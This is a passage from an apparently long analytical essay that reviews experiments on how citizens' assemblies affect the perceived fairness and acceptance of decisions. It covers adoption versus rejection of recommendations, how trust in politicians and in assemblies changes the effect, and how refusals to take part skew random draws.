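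Participants then read one of six versions of the story, assigned at random. A third read that no assembly had taken part, a third that an assembly had recommended what they wanted, and a third that it had recommended the opposite. Within each group, half read that parliament made the final decision and half that voters did. All 1,309 participants read that the decision had gone against what they wanted.

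Every participant in this experiment read that parliament had decided against their preference, so whenever parliament honoured the assembly's recommendation, the participant disagreed with that recommendation too. Someone who wanted a basic income read either that the assembly had advised against it and parliament had agreed, or that the assembly had advised in favour and parliament had refused. Participants therefore had a group of well-informed fellow citizens on their side only when parliament rejected the recommendation.

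Respondents answered three questions about fairness and two about acceptance, which the researchers combined into a 0 to 10 scale for each. When parliament decided without an assembly, respondents on the losing side rated fairness at about 4.8 and acceptance at about 5.6. An assembly raised fairness by 0.70 points and acceptance by 0.36, averaged across cases where its recommendation was honoured and cases where it was overruled. The acceptance effect is 0.14 standard deviations. Assuming a bell curve, as before, a random person who read about an assembly would be more accepting than a random person who did not about 54 times in 100.

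Most of the benefit depended on whether the assembly's recommendation was honoured. An honoured recommendation raised the perceived fairness of the procedure by 0.96 points and acceptance of the result by 0.58. An overruled one still raised fairness by 0.45 points, but the 0.14-point rise in acceptance was too small to distinguish from chance. The gains came from study participants with little trust in politicians.

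A referendum raised perceived fairness by 1.47 points and acceptance by 1.15 compared with a decision by parliament, which was more than either version of the assembly did. This may be entirely because everyone can vote in a referendum, while almost nobody gets a seat in an assembly. Assemblies are expensive, and Germann and colleagues wonder whether they are worth the money if the aim is perceived legitimacy, though assemblies may also improve public debate.

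The researchers found no clear difference between people's reactions when politicians overruled an assembly and when voters did, though they had expected people to take it worse from politicians. Where parliament had the last word, as it usually would, a recommendation that was followed added 1.24 points to fairness and 0.80 to acceptance. One that was overruled added 0.31 and 0.06, neither of which is distinguishable from zero.

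Many participants missed or forgot key details of the story. Shortly after reading it, 22% could not say correctly whether an assembly had been involved, and 27% were wrong about whether parliament or the voters had decided. Among those who had read about an assembly, 34% could not recall its recommendation. Of all participants, 40% could not recall the final decision, even though they had just rated it. These lapses probably make the estimated effects too small, because people cannot react to a detail they missed. The main results were similar among the roughly 40% who remembered everything, although selecting people by what they remembered afterwards can itself introduce bias. Readers of real news, who are not paid to finish an article, are unlikely to remember more.

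The researchers also checked whether "losers" accepted the decision because the assembly had changed their minds about basic income. This is unlikely, because participants changed their minds equally often in all six versions.

Another limitation is that 71% of Germann and colleagues' sample favoured a basic income, compared with 55% in an earlier representative survey. Most participants therefore read that the country had turned down a reform they wanted. People may react differently to having a new rule imposed on them, and the study covered only one policy.

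### How much the result itself matters

Nobody wins in the Irish experiment, so it cannot show how much a good procedure matters compared with getting what you want. *Process vs. Outcome?* (Werner and Marien, 2022) makes that comparison with twelve experiments from the Netherlands and Sweden. Its main finding is that in all twelve, people judged a participatory process fairer than a decision by representatives, even when the result was unfavourable to them.

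Three of the experiments were Dutch and tested a citizen forum, a small mini-public. Participants watched a cartoon in which their municipality faced one of three decisions: whether to house 150 Syrian refugees, whether to spend extra money on police patrols or on social workers who help children with homework, or which of those two services to cut. In one version, the mayor and aldermen decided. In the other, 40 residents chosen by lot discussed the matter for a day, and the municipality did what most of them wanted.

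Werner and Marien report in their appendix that, on a scale from 0 to 1, the forum raised perceived fairness by 0.09 in the refugee case, 0.24 when there was money to spend and 0.07 when there were cuts to make. Getting the preferred result raised it by 0.13, 0.04 and 0.09 respectively. The forum mattered far more than the result only in the spending case, where the choice was between two welcome improvements and nobody had much to lose. The forum helped people who didn't get their preferred result about as much as those who did. Two of its three effects are close to the Irish figure for an honoured recommendation, which would be 0.10 on this scale. An honoured recommendation is the right comparison because the municipality in the Dutch story always followed the forum.

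The Swedish experiments by Peter Esaiasson and colleagues mostly tested direct votes. In some, school classes received real money, the equivalent of about $290 on average, and decided whether to give it to Doctors Without Borders or spend it on a celebration. In six of these nine experiments, winning raised perceived fairness more than the participatory procedure did. In the one with a representative sample of 1,001 adults, the procedure raised perceived fairness by 0.12 and winning raised it by 0.26.

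This is awkward for procedural fairness theory, because the fairness of a procedure should not depend on who won. If people call a procedure fair partly because they like the result, then some of the perceived fairness that researchers record is satisfaction with the result. The Swedish findings on acceptance are even more awkward for the theory, because getting the preferred result typically had about twice as much effect on acceptance as the procedure did, even when the procedure was a direct vote by everyone concerned.

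An assembly could increase acceptance more by finding a policy that fewer people dislike than by getting people to accept one they dislike. Scenario experiments miss this benefit because they hold the decision constant, or choose it at random, and change only the description of how it was made.

### The Belgian experiment

Van Dijk and Lefevere ran their experiment in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking region of Belgium, in the summer of 2020. The 3,102 participants belonged to a university's survey panel, which over-represented men, older people, graduates and people interested in politics. Participants first ranked eight ways to improve transport, such as investing in bicycle lanes or railways.

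Three groups then read mock newspaper articles about a panel of 50 randomly selected citizens. The Flemish government had asked the panel how to spend an extra €10 million on transport. After hearing experts, talking in small groups and voting anonymously, the panel recommended two of the eight measures. All three groups read that the government was not obliged to follow this advice. One group read that the government adopted both measures, another that it adopted one and replaced the other with a measure of its own, and the third that it ignored the panel and chose two different measures. Two comparison groups read that the government had chosen the measures without a citizens' panel, either after internal discussion or after consulting experts and interest groups.

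The measures in the articles were chosen at random, so whether the government followed the panel did not depend on what the participant wanted. This avoids the Irish arrangement, in which the assembly always agreed with the participant when it was about to be overruled.

Compared with a government deciding after internal discussion, full adoption raised perceived fairness by 0.64 points and acceptance by 0.45 on scales from 1 to 7, while complete rejection lowered fairness by 0.64 and acceptance by 0.53. These averages include the roughly one third of participants who did not meet the researchers' standard for following the experiment properly. Excluding them made the effects somewhat larger.

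Partial adoption also lowered the ratings, by 0.15 to 0.32 points depending on the question. Van Dijk and Lefevere had made no prediction about partial adoption and treat the result as exploratory. If it holds up, it is a problem for most organisers of public input, because an advisory body's recommendations are usually adopted only in part. OpenAI did roughly this with the Model Spec changes that came out of its 2025 exercise.

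Trust in the government changed less, as one would expect after a single article. With full adoption, trust in the government to make good decisions about transport rose by 0.20 points, but general trust did not rise measurably. With rejection, general trust fell by 0.24 points and trust on transport by 0.26. Van Dijk and Lefevere found similar results with the second comparison group, in which the government had consulted experts and interest groups, except that the gain in trust on transport was no longer distinguishable from chance.

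The Irish and Belgian scales have different lengths, so the table gives each effect as a percentage of the scale's range.

| What happened to the recommendation | Fairness, Ireland | Fairness, Belgium | Acceptance, Ireland | Acceptance, Belgium |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully adopted | +10% | +11% | +6% | +8% |
| Rejected | +5% | −11% | +1%, may be chance | −9% |

The two experiments found very similar benefits from adoption, but their results on rejection differ by far more than chance would explain. The Belgian loss of acceptance would be about 0.9 points on the Irish scale, whereas the margin of error around the Irish result runs from roughly −0.2 to +0.5.

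### Why ignoring people can be worse than not asking

Psychologists had described something like the Belgian result decades earlier and called it the frustration effect. Being asked raises people's expectations, so a refusal disappoints them more than if nobody had asked. Van Dijk and Lefevere illustrate it with an experiment by the political scientists John Hibbing and Elizabeth Theiss-Morse, in which one person decided how to divide $20 with each participant. Participants believed he had been chosen by chance, but he was working for the researchers and always kept $17 and handed over $3. Half of the participants could say something to him before he decided. They rated him as less fair and were less satisfied with the decision than those who could not.

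The game differs from an assembly in two ways. The participants in the game spoke for themselves, while the wider public only reads that other people spoke at an assembly. The decider also kept the money, whereas a minister who overrules an assembly usually doesn't profit from it. A company that invites the public to propose rules for its AI and then rejects the costly ones is closer to the decider with the $17, because it also keeps money by rejecting them.

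The Irish result is therefore puzzling, because the frustration effect predicts a loss there too. The comparison groups probably explain part of the difference. The Irish participants who read that no assembly took part had just learned that one was possible and what it would have done. Some of them may have rated the procedure lower because the authorities had chosen not to hold one. The Belgian comparison groups read about an ordinary government decision, and an overruled assembly looks worse against that than against the procedure in the Irish comparison.

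This cannot be the full explanation, because the gap between adoption and rejection does not depend on the comparison group. For acceptance, that gap was about 16% of the scale in Belgium and 7% in Ireland when parliament made the decision. For some reason, rejection had a larger effect in the Belgian story, or adoption had a smaller effect in the Irish one.

One possible explanation is which side the assembly took. Irish participants whose assembly was overruled had just learned that a group of ordinary people had studied the question and agreed with them, which may have eased their disappointment. This is far from certain, because Germann and colleagues had expected losers to resent the decision more if an assembly had backed them.

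The refusals also differed. In Ireland, parliament or the voters rejected the assembly's advice on a major reform that divided the country. The Flemish government asked 50 people how to spend a modest sum, received two ordinary suggestions and picked two others from the same list, which looks more like a snub. The Irish are also more used to assemblies whose advice is not adopted, and may have expected less. If expectations drive the frustration effect, it should be weak wherever people expect little, as most Germans who had heard of assemblies apparently did. An experiment that used both stories in one country could distinguish between these explanations.

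Van Dijk and Lefevere did not test whether giving reasons would help, and they recommend this as a subject for further work. Esaiasson, Gilljam and Persson (2017), in *Responsiveness beyond policy satisfaction*, found that people were more willing to accept a decision if politicians listened to them and explained it, and that this increased acceptance more than following majority opinion did. However, it worked only if people were convinced that the politicians had paid attention, and people who disliked the decision were hard to convince. Settles similarly found that participants took dismissal without justification as disrespect but could accept an unfavourable result if officials were open about it. A good explanation would probably reduce the Belgian losses, but least among people who disliked the decision.

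### How likely adoption has to be

A government has to decide whether to convene an assembly before it knows what the assembly will recommend, so it takes a gamble. The Belgian figures allow a rough calculation of the odds it needs. Suppose that the government will adopt either everything or nothing, and that p is the probability that it adopts everything. The expected change in acceptance, compared with never having asked, is then

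0.45 × p − 0.53 × (1 − p)

This is positive only if p exceeds 0.53 / (0.45 + 0.53), or about 54%. For perceived fairness, the threshold is 50% because the gain and the loss are equal.

The 54% threshold is a rough estimate. About 620 people read each version. If their answers had a standard deviation of 1.5 points (my assumption, but a typical value for such a scale), the true threshold could plausibly be anywhere between 40% and 70%. The Irish figures show no threshold, because a rejected recommendation did no measurable harm.

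The Belgian threshold is probably higher for the people whose acceptance matters most. Among participants who strongly disliked the measures the government chose, Van Dijk and Lefevere could not distinguish the gain in acceptance under full adoption from zero, while the loss under rejection seemed to grow the less people liked the measures. The threshold would also rise if more people heard about refusals than about adoptions. If twice as many did, it would be about 70%. Refusals may get more coverage, since a quarrel between a government and its own assembly seems more newsworthy, but this is a guess, not a finding.

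Van Dijk and Lefevere cite two counts of what happened to recommendations in practice. In 55 mini-publics that the OECD traced, authorities implemented all of the recommendations in about four cases out of ten, some in five and none in one. In 39 Spanish participation exercises of various kinds, they implemented all in about one case out of ten, some in eight and none in one. If these outcomes affected acceptance as they did in Belgium, where partial adoption lowered it by 0.15 to 0.32 points, the average effect would be close to zero for the OECD cases (−0.03 to +0.05) and a loss of 0.13 to 0.26 points for the Spanish ones. These estimates are rough, because adopting a measure is not the same as implementing it, and partial adoption can mean nine recommendations out of ten or one. But they suggest that an ordinary record of follow-through gains little or no acceptance among people who hear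 about it.

The French Citizens' Convention for Climate did worse than usual. The government rejected 53% of its recommendations and modified most of the rest, leaving about 10% intact. These figures are not directly comparable with the 54% threshold, which applies to the chance that a whole package succeeds. But someone who reads about one of the convention's proposals, picked at random, has a 47% chance of reading about a success if they count modified proposals as adopted, and about a 10% chance if they count them as rejected.

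How people see a modified proposal therefore matters, but neither experiment tested it. The Belgian government either adopted a measure or did not, and the Irish decision was a yes or no. Neither study covered an authority that never replies, which Settles's interviewees complained about. The French convention also received a lot of media attention, mostly sceptical according to research that Suiter and colleagues cite, so more people than usual probably followed what happened to it.

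Both experiments also asked participants about only one assembly and a single decision, whereas a real public sees over time how its government treats such bodies. Germann and colleagues found no backlash in Ireland but think one could develop if authorities repeatedly overruled assemblies.

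## When distrust strengthens the effect and when it reverses it

The Irish experiment is somewhat encouraging for anyone organising public input in a distrustful country, because the people who responded to the assembly were those with little trust in politicians. In an experiment on pandemic rules in the United States and Britain, however, people who distrusted citizens' assemblies became less willing to follow a rule when they read that an assembly had recommended it. The two results are fairly easy to reconcile, because the Irish experiment asked about trust in politicians and the other asked about trust in assemblies themselves.

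### Compensation or discounting

Germann and colleagues predicted that participation would compensate for distrust in Ireland. People who think politicians look after themselves have more to gain from an assembly, because it gives ordinary people a part in the decision. It adds little for people who trust politicians and are content to let them decide.

The rival prediction is that distrustful people discount the procedure along with everything else the authorities do. They may doubt that the draw was random, that the experts were neutral or that the members wrote their own recommendations. A fair procedure cannot make a decision more acceptable to people who don't believe the procedure was fair.

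Both predictions fit into one equation:

acceptance = a + b·participation + c·trust + d·(participation × trust)

Participation is 1 for people who read that citizens took part and 0 for people who read that they did not. Trust runs from 0 to 10. Among people who read that citizens did not take part, a is the level of acceptance at zero trust and c is the increase in acceptance associated with each extra point of trust. The effect of participation on a person's acceptance is b + d·trust, where b is the effect at zero trust and d is how much the effect changes with each extra point.

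Compensation means that d is negative. If b were 1 and d were −0.1, for example, participation would raise acceptance by a full point among people with no trust, by half a point in the middle of the scale and not at all among people with complete trust. Discounting means that d is positive. If b were 0.2 and d were 0.05, participation would raise acceptance among everybody, but more among the trusting. Participation lowers acceptance among the distrustful only if b is negative. If d is positive, the effect then crosses zero where trust equals −b/d, so an average effect near zero can combine gains for some people with losses for others.

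### People who distrust politicians

Germann and colleagues asked their Irish participants to rate their trust in politicians from 0 to 10, then compared those who answered 5 or less with those who answered 6 or more. Among the more trusting, an assembly made no detectable difference to perceived fairness or acceptance, even when parliament or the voters followed its recommendation. Among the less trusting, it mattered a good deal whether an assembly took part and whether its recommendation was followed. A referendum also had a larger effect on the less trusting, but it gave the more trusting a small boost too.

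This is compensation, with a negative d. The result did not depend on exactly where the researchers drew the line between the groups. Two other ways of dividing the sample showed no such contrast. The assembly had similar effects on people who did and did not think basic income important, and on people with strong and weak opinions about it.

The researchers estimated the effect separately in each group, so the difference between the groups could be due to chance, but a rough calculation suggests it was not. An honoured recommendation raised acceptance by 0.58 points on average. If half the participants trusted politicians and gained nothing, the other half must have gained about 1.16 points. The margin of error for the difference between two such halves would be about 0.7 points, so chance is unlikely to explain a gap of 1.16, though it could easily produce a gap half that size. The "low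 trust" group also included people who chose the exact midpoint of the scale, so not everyone in it was deeply disaffected.

Surveys of who supports the idea of mini-publics mostly fit the same pattern. For *Public support for deliberative citizens’ assemblies selected through sortition* (selection by lot), Pilet, Bol and colleagues (2023) surveyed about 15,000 people in 15 Western European countries in the spring of 2020. They asked whether it was a good idea to let randomly selected citizens make decisions instead of politicians. Average support was 4.32 on a scale from 0 to 10. About 18% chose 0, a "very bad idea", and 6% chose 10.

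Support was higher among people with less education, people who found politics too complicated and, above all, people with a low opinion of political elites. On a 1-to-4 scale of that opinion, each point lower went with 0.66 points more support, or about 2 points across the whole scale. (The article's text gives 2.72, which does not fit its regression table.) The pattern appeared in nearly all 15 countries. General dissatisfaction with democracy, however, did not go with greater support. If anything, satisfied people were very slightly more supportive.

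Bedock and Pilet (2020), in *Who Supports Citizens Selected by Lot to be the Main Policymakers?*, used the 2017 French Election Study to examine an equally radical proposal, in which citizens drawn by lot make the most important decisions. Van Dijk, Werner and Marien (2024), in *The perceived problem-solving potential of deliberative minipublics*, list that study among several that found more support among the dissatisfied. They also object that questions about replacing politicians do not describe real mini-publics, which nearly always have an advisory role. The objection is fair, because a person who hates politicians may agree to replace them with anybody, including randomly chosen citizens. Goldberg and Bächtiger, whose survey work Germann and colleagues cite, found that citizens prefer mini-publics' recommendations to be non-binding.

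Van Dijk and colleagues asked 1,579 Belgians which problems they saw in politics and how well mini-publics would deal with each. The discontented saw the most potential in mini-publics. They expected only moderate performance, but they rated current politics so low that even this looked like an improvement. This is close to the reasoning behind compensation, and it suggests that their support is more than a way of expressing anger.

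People can like the idea of an assembly and still refuse to accept its decisions. Pilet and colleagues tested how far support depends on the expected result by telling half their respondents what share of their compatriots agreed with them on European integration, social benefits and immigration. Among those respondents, support for letting an assembly decide generally rose with that share. Some of the enthusiasm among people who dislike elites may therefore come from the hope that an assembly would decide their way. The surveys show who is open to a mini-public, but d concerns how acceptance changes after a mini-public has taken part, and measuring that requires an experiment.

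### People who distrust the citizens' body

Muradova and Suiter (2022), in *Public compliance with difficult political decisions in times of a pandemic*, ran their experiment in April 2020 with 1,047 Americans and 1,041 Britons. Everyone read a realistic news item about extending the COVID-19 lockdown until May 15. In one version, the extension followed the recommendation of a citizens' assembly in which 1,000 randomly chosen people had met online for five days with medical experts and economists. In another, the recommendation came from a committee of elected politicians, and in a third, from an online consultation open to anybody. The comparison group read only about the extension.

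Participants then rated their willingness to comply with the lockdown "for as long as it takes" from 0 to 10. The comparison group averaged 8.76. Those who read about the assembly averaged 0.19 points lower, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

Before they read the news, participants had also rated how far citizens' assemblies can be trusted to make informed decisions. Among people with the lowest trust, Muradova and Suiter's model puts willingness to comply at 7.91 without an assembly and 7.09 with one. At the highest trust the figures are 9.36 and 9.61. These four numbers are enough to fill in the equation:

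willingness = 7.91 − 0.82·assembly + 0.145·trust + 0.107·(assembly × trust)

Here d is positive and b is negative, so participation backfires among the distrustful. The effect changes from negative to positive at a trust rating of about 7.7 (0.82 / 0.107). Americans rated their trust in assemblies at 5.69 on average and Britons at 5.9, both below that point.

| Trust in citizens' assemblies | Willingness without an assembly | Willingness with an assembly | Effect |
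| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 7.91 | 7.09 | −0.82 |
| 3 | 8.35 | 7.85 | −0.50 |
| 5.8 (about average) | 8.75 | 8.55 | −0.20 |
| 7.7 | 9.03 | 9.03 | 0 |
| 10 | 9.36 | 9.61 | +0.25 |

The middle rows are linear interpolations between the two end rows. The row for average trust almost exactly matches the overall effect, as it should. If trust ratings follow a bell curve, only about one participant in six was above the crossing point. An organiser who expected the average citizen to respond like someone with high trust in assemblies would have been wrong about most people in this sample, even though the trust question came with a note that assemblies had worked well around the world.

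The exact point where the estimated effect crosses zero deserves little weight. Based on the margins of error that Muradova and Suiter report, the loss at zero trust is 0.82, give or take roughly 0.7, and the gain at the top of the scale is 0.25, give or take roughly 0.5. So the loss is probably real, but the gain could be zero, in which case the line might not cross zero anywhere on the scale. Very few people chose 0. At a trust level of 3, which is still clearly distrustful, the estimated loss is half a point. Muradova and Suiter call the effects small, warn that the study may have had too few people for this kind of analysis, and want someone to repeat it.

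The scale's upper limit may also have hidden part of the gain. People with complete trust in assemblies already scored 9.36 out of 10 without one, so their score could rise by at most 0.64 points but could fall much further.

Neither the politicians' committee (8.09) nor the open consultation (7.97) lowered scores among the most distrustful. A recommendation from someone other than the government was therefore not enough to put them off, and something about the assembly itself did so. The consultation is a weaker comparison than the committee, because fewer than half of those who read about it could remember it afterwards, compared with about nine in ten for the assembly.

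Muradova and Suiter found that using an assembly in an emergency reduced compliance among people who cared most about individual freedom and consultation. At the far end of that scale, willingness to comply fell from 6.26 to 5.46. They had expected the opposite, with the strongest reaction among people who want firm government in a crisis, who may have thought that a government with time to convene 1,000 citizens was not facing a serious one. Muradova and Suiter suggest that people who value freedom and consultation want a voice of their own and object to being led by a group of fellow citizens they could not join. This is a serious problem for advocates of assemblies, who tend to assume that people who value having a say will welcome an assembly even if they are not in it.

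Distrust of the body does not always have this effect. *Do Voters Trust Deliberative Minipublics?* (Már and Gastil, 2021) examines Citizens' Initiative Reviews in California, Massachusetts and Oregon, in which a small panel of citizens studies an upcoming ballot proposal and writes a one-page statement for voters. Már and Gastil surveyed 1,561 people in the last weeks before the November 2018 elections. Trust in mini-publics averaged 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1, and at least a third of respondents were unsure about each question. Only 25% would trust a mini-public to make decisions for the public, while 39% would not.

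The statements influenced some voters anyway. In Oregon, 54% of people who saw only the official voters' pamphlet favoured a bond to pay for affordable housing, compared with 36% of those who also saw the panel's statement. In Massachusetts, the statement made people better informed about the measure but did not change how they intended to vote. Neither effect was clearly larger among people who trusted mini-publics. The only hint of a difference was in Massachusetts, where people who distrusted mini-publics may have learned more from the statement.

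So d was roughly zero here, although the margins of error are wide, especially in Oregon, where the sample was small. This is probably because voters could check the statement against what they already knew and decide for themselves. They could learn what a measure would cost even if they thought little of the people who wrote the statement. In the lockdown experiment, the government had already made the rule, and the assembly's recommendation was offered as a reason to obey it, so its influence depended on what people thought of the assembly.

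Már and Gastil also tested whether describing the panel in more detail would raise trust. They told some Californians that its members were randomly selected, had met for four days, had heard independent experts or had heard advocates from both sides. None of these details raised trust, and mentioning the advocates lowered it slightly, by 0.04 on the scale from 0 to 1. Már and Gastil had expected all four features to reassure people, as organisers usually do. A brief description of good design apparently does not win over sceptics, though they might respond differently to seeing the panel at work.

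In laboratory experiments by van den Bos, Wilke and Lind (1998), people who knew nothing about an authority's trustworthiness reacted better to its decision if it had given them a say. Having a say mattered less to people who had learned that the authority was trustworthy or that it was untrustworthy. De Cremer and Tyler (2007) found that fair procedures increased cooperation more when people trusted the authority.

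The effect in the 1998 result was largest among people who did not know what to think, so a straight line cannot describe it. Most surveys would place both these people and the firmly distrustful in the lower half of a trust scale, so the two groups may need separating. Someone who has never heard of citizens' assemblies can still learn from a fair procedure that a particular assembly is honest, while someone who is certain that the organiser is corrupt has already judged the procedure. In a country where officials have broken promises for decades, more people will be firmly distrustful of the government, but perhaps not yet of a new citizens' body.

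### Two kinds of trust

The Irish study divided people by their trust in politicians, and the lockdown study by their trust in the citizens' body. Both results can hold at once if the effect of participation depends on each separately:

effect of participation = b + p·(trust in politicians) + q·(trust in the citizens' body)

with p negative and q positive. This gives four combinations. The entries in the table are predictions, because neither study reports results for all four.

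| | Trusts the citizens' body | Distrusts the citizens' body |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Trusts politicians** | Little change, since the person would probably have accepted the politicians' decision | Possible loss: politicians seem to have handed their job to amateurs |
| **Distrusts politicians** | Largest gain, provided that somebody acts on the recommendation | No gain or a loss: the body looks incompetent, or looks like cover for the politicians |

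Much depends on whether people who distrust politicians also distrust citizens' assemblies. In Western Europe, people with a low opinion of elites tend to like assemblies more. If the same was true in Ireland, the participants who distrusted politicians also had the most faith in the assembly, and some of their gain came from that faith. In a country where people who distrust politicians distrust everything connected with politics, the same experiment could find no gain among them.

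This probably does not explain the whole Irish result. Using the slope from the lockdown study, moving from no trust in assemblies to complete trust changes the effect by 1.07 points, which is about the gap between the Irish groups in the calculation above. To explain that gap, the groups would have to differ in their trust in assemblies by about the full scale, and they cannot have differed that much. But the comparison is loose, because the two studies measured different outcomes in very different circumstances. Muradova and Suiter also asked about trust in politicians and used it as a control, so their data could show whether that trust changes the assembly's effect.

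France is an example of this mixture in a country where few people trust the government. Equality by Lot's *Courant* (2026), a blog post with translated excerpts from an article by the political scientist Dimitri Courant, reports a survey in which 17% of respondents trusted the government, while 50% trusted citizens' assemblies and 35% did not. The overlap between these answers isn't given, but the totals imply that between 33% and 50% of respondents trusted assemblies but not the government, and between 18% and 35% trusted neither. The first group, which is the most promising combination in the table, is therefore probably the largest in France, and the second, the least promising, is also substantial.

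The Cevipof barometer of February 2026 suggests a similar balance. In it, 22% of respondents trusted politics and 71% supported holding citizens' conventions on social questions, according to CESE, an advisory council that has hosted such conventions in France. Supporting a convention is less demanding than trusting one, which may explain the higher figure.

The French answers also suggest that the table is too simple. Of those who did not trust assemblies, 56% agreed that assemblies are "a scam which allows politicians to buy time and engage in public relations", which is about one French adult in five. These people seem to distrust the politicians who convene the assembly and decide what to do with its advice, rather than ordinary citizens' ability to deliberate. The lockdown study's question was about whether assemblies make informed decisions, which is closer to a doubt about competence.

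Better experts and more time might reassure people who doubt an assembly's competence, but they would not reassure people who expect the minister to ignore its report. Giving the assembly more power might help with that second group, and Equality by Lot reports that 53% of respondents would support replacing the Senate with a chamber chosen by lot. Yet more people opposed letting citizens' assemblies write laws (44%) than supported it (35%), so giving assemblies more power would also lose some people's support. The reasons respondents chose most often for giving assemblies a role in lawmaking were that members do not seek re-election (44%) and that they are "people like me" (43%). Respondents were least likely to choose the quality of deliberation and access to experts, which organisers tend to advertise.

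### Distrustful people and distrustful societies

All of these experiments compare individuals within a country, or within two similar ones. To see what that leaves out, call a person's trust T and the average trust in their country M. The effect of participation might then be

b + d·(T − M) + g·M

The difference it makes to be more trusting than one's compatriots is d, and the difference it makes to live in a trusting country is g. A study of a single country can estimate d but not g, because M is the same for everyone in it. The Irish result suggests that d is negative for trust in politicians. A government in Peru that wants to know how the public would receive an assembly also needs g, which could be positive or negative.

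Nobody has estimated g for acceptance in these studies, and research on support for mini-publics has only begun to look at it. In *Place that Does(n't) Matter?*, Sipma, Talukder and Paulis call context the missing dimension of this research and propose to compare regions of Western Europe. In *Are Deliberative Mini-Publics Attractive Only to Citizens Living in Consolidated Democracies?*, Paulis compared six European countries with India, Japan, Malaysia and Thailand. People who distrusted institutions were more supportive of mini-publics in the European countries but less supportive in the Asian ones.

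If that holds up, whether higher individual trust goes with more support or less depends on where one asks. Paulis attributes the difference to levels of democratisation. One possible reason is that where people have had little chance to vote a government out, a body the government convenes may look like one more part of the state, so the people who want it are those who like the state. But ten countries is a small sample, and Japan, a long-established democracy, fits this explanation badly. The comparison shows that a European pattern can fail elsewhere, but it doesn't show that low trust is the cause, since Asia is not simply a stand-in for low trust.

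Results also vary within Europe. *Searching for Determinants of Support for Mini-Publics* (2025) reports a Polish survey from February 2024 in which people who were satisfied with democracy were more supportive of new ways of making decisions. People who felt they had influence over the government were less supportive, which is closer to the compensation explanation. Poland had changed government two months before the survey, so satisfaction may partly have reflected whether people supported the new government. In Western Europe, a low opinion of elites was linked to support in nearly all the countries that Pilet and colleagues surveyed, which included Greece and Italy as well as Norway and Denmark. The European pattern is therefore not obviously confined to well-governed countries with a disaffected minority.

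Ireland is also a special case because, as Germann and colleagues note, the state had already set up three mini-publics in less than ten years by the time of the experiment. Irish people who distrusted politicians could remember an assembly that had led to a change in the constitution, which gave them good reason to put some faith in the next one. People with the same distrust in a country with no such record would have to rely on the organiser's assurances.

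Scenario experiments also assume that participants believe the organiser. Participants are told that a computer or a lottery picked the members and that experts informed them, and they have little reason to suspect a trick. In Peru, people reading an official announcement of a random draw would wonder whether the members had been picked for their family connections. To study this suspicion, an experimenter would have to vary who vouches for the draw.

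The trust figures suggest where countries might fall in the table of four combinations. Greece, with little trust in government but middling trust between strangers, could have the combination that worked in Ireland. El Salvador, where people trust the government far more than they trust one another, is closer to the opposite combination, where an assembly may add nothing and could do harm. Peru, with very little of either kind of trust, looks like the hardest case. These placements are guesses, because trusting strangers in general is different from trusting 150 of them who have spent four weekends with experts. In the lockdown study, the correlation between the two was only 0.26. But when Muradova and Suiter replaced trust in assemblies with general trust in other people in their model, the results hardly changed. Although exploratory, that analysis is a reason to take low social trust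 seriously.

There is also a case for optimism about countries like Peru. In Norway, only a minority distrust the government, and some of them may be suspicious by temperament or loyal to a party that encourages distrust. In Peru, the average citizen distrusts the government and may have good reason to. Distrust based on how officials behave should be easier to change, because officials can behave differently, although a single assembly would be a small exception to a long record.

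## Who takes part, who organises and who pays

Real assemblies have difficulty matching those described in scenario experiments. Most people who are invited decline, and whoever pays for the assembly usually has an interest in the result.

### How refusals distort a random draw

Only 3% of the people invited to the G1000, a Belgian mini-public, agreed to attend. The figure was 7% for British Columbia's assembly on electoral reform and 8% for the Dutch Civic Forum. Of those the organisers then selected, only 70%, 63% and 52% respectively turned up.

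An assembly can misrepresent the population by chance or because some people refuse to take part. If half the country holds an opinion, an assembly of 100 will be off by at least five percentage points in more than a third of draws, even if everyone invited accepts. A bigger assembly reduces this error, but not the error from refusals. Suppose 60% of a country distrusts the government, and 2% of them accept an invitation, compared with 6% of everyone else. Out of 10,000 people invited, 120 distrustful people and 240 others accept, so only a third of the pool is distrustful. Inviting 100,000 people would make the pool ten times as large but leave that share unchanged.

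Organisers try to correct for refusals with stratification, drawing members from the volunteers to match the population on traits such as age and gender. They can match only a few traits, because two genders, four age groups, four levels of education and five regions already make 160 combinations, more than most assemblies have seats. Organisers also rarely ask about political attitudes. If distrustful people refuse more often within every group, stratification replaces a distrustful young woman from the north with a trusting one.

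People who distrust an institution have good reasons to refuse its invitation to an assembly, since they would have to give up several weekends and expect to be ignored. Bechtold, Gangl and colleagues (2024), who tested different invitation letters on 14,999 people, note that the people whose views an assembly most needs are often the hardest to reach, and that people are sceptical of invitations from government.

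In a rare measurement of how assembly members differ from the public, 80% of the members of Luxembourg's 2022 national climate assembly were satisfied with the government, compared with 60% of the population, and 43% found politics very interesting, compared with 24%. Satisfaction is not quite the same as trust, but the gap suggests that people who distrust the government may have been under-represented. Pilet and colleagues found that people with less education and a low opinion of political elites like the idea of assemblies most, so the people most attracted to assemblies may be among the least likely to sit in one.

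Lisbon shows how far a council's members can differ from the wider public. The city set up an annual citizens' council in 2022, and Lisbon City Council's *Summary Report* (2022) cites the 49% abstention rate at the previous year's municipal election as part of the background. But people had to put their own names forward, and 2,351 did, all but six of them online. An outside association drew 50 members from this list. Attendance was good, as expected among volunteers, with 43 members present each day.

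For the third council, in 2024, the city also wrote to a random sample of residents, and 35 of the 50 members had received a letter. Recipients still had to sign up, and the city did not pay members, though it provided meals and, on request, transport. According to the official evaluation, *Relatório de Avaliação Terceira Edição do Conselho de Cidadãos de Lisboa* (Duarte, Fernandes and Pereira, 2024), 45 of the 50 had a degree, compared with 41% of the city's population. Seven had doctorates. Only one had nine years of education or less, compared with 37% of the population.

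According to the evaluation, the draw was stratified by gender, age, area, ethnic origin and socioeconomic level. *Who Participates in Deliberative Democracy (and Does it Matter)?*, a paper on the same assembly, says the draw was not stratified and reports that members more often had white-collar jobs, much like elected politicians. Either way, the procedure let graduates take nine in ten seats. The evaluation's summary still describes the members as diverse and representative.

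Taking part did little to raise these volunteers' trust either. Duarte and colleagues surveyed them before and after, and compared them with residents who had not taken part. The volunteers became more convinced that the city's decisions match what the majority wants, and their trust in the city council rose slightly. Their trust in parties and politicians did not change significantly, and they disagreed about whether their work would influence decisions.

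### How the public reacts to a skewed assembly

A second Irish experiment, in November and December 2022, tested whether such distortions matter to the wider public. As in the first experiment, its 1,308 participants each read about a parliamentary decision on universal basic income that went against what they wanted. This time, whenever the scenario included an assembly, parliament followed its recommendation, so those participants were judging a process in which parliament had followed a recommendation they disliked.

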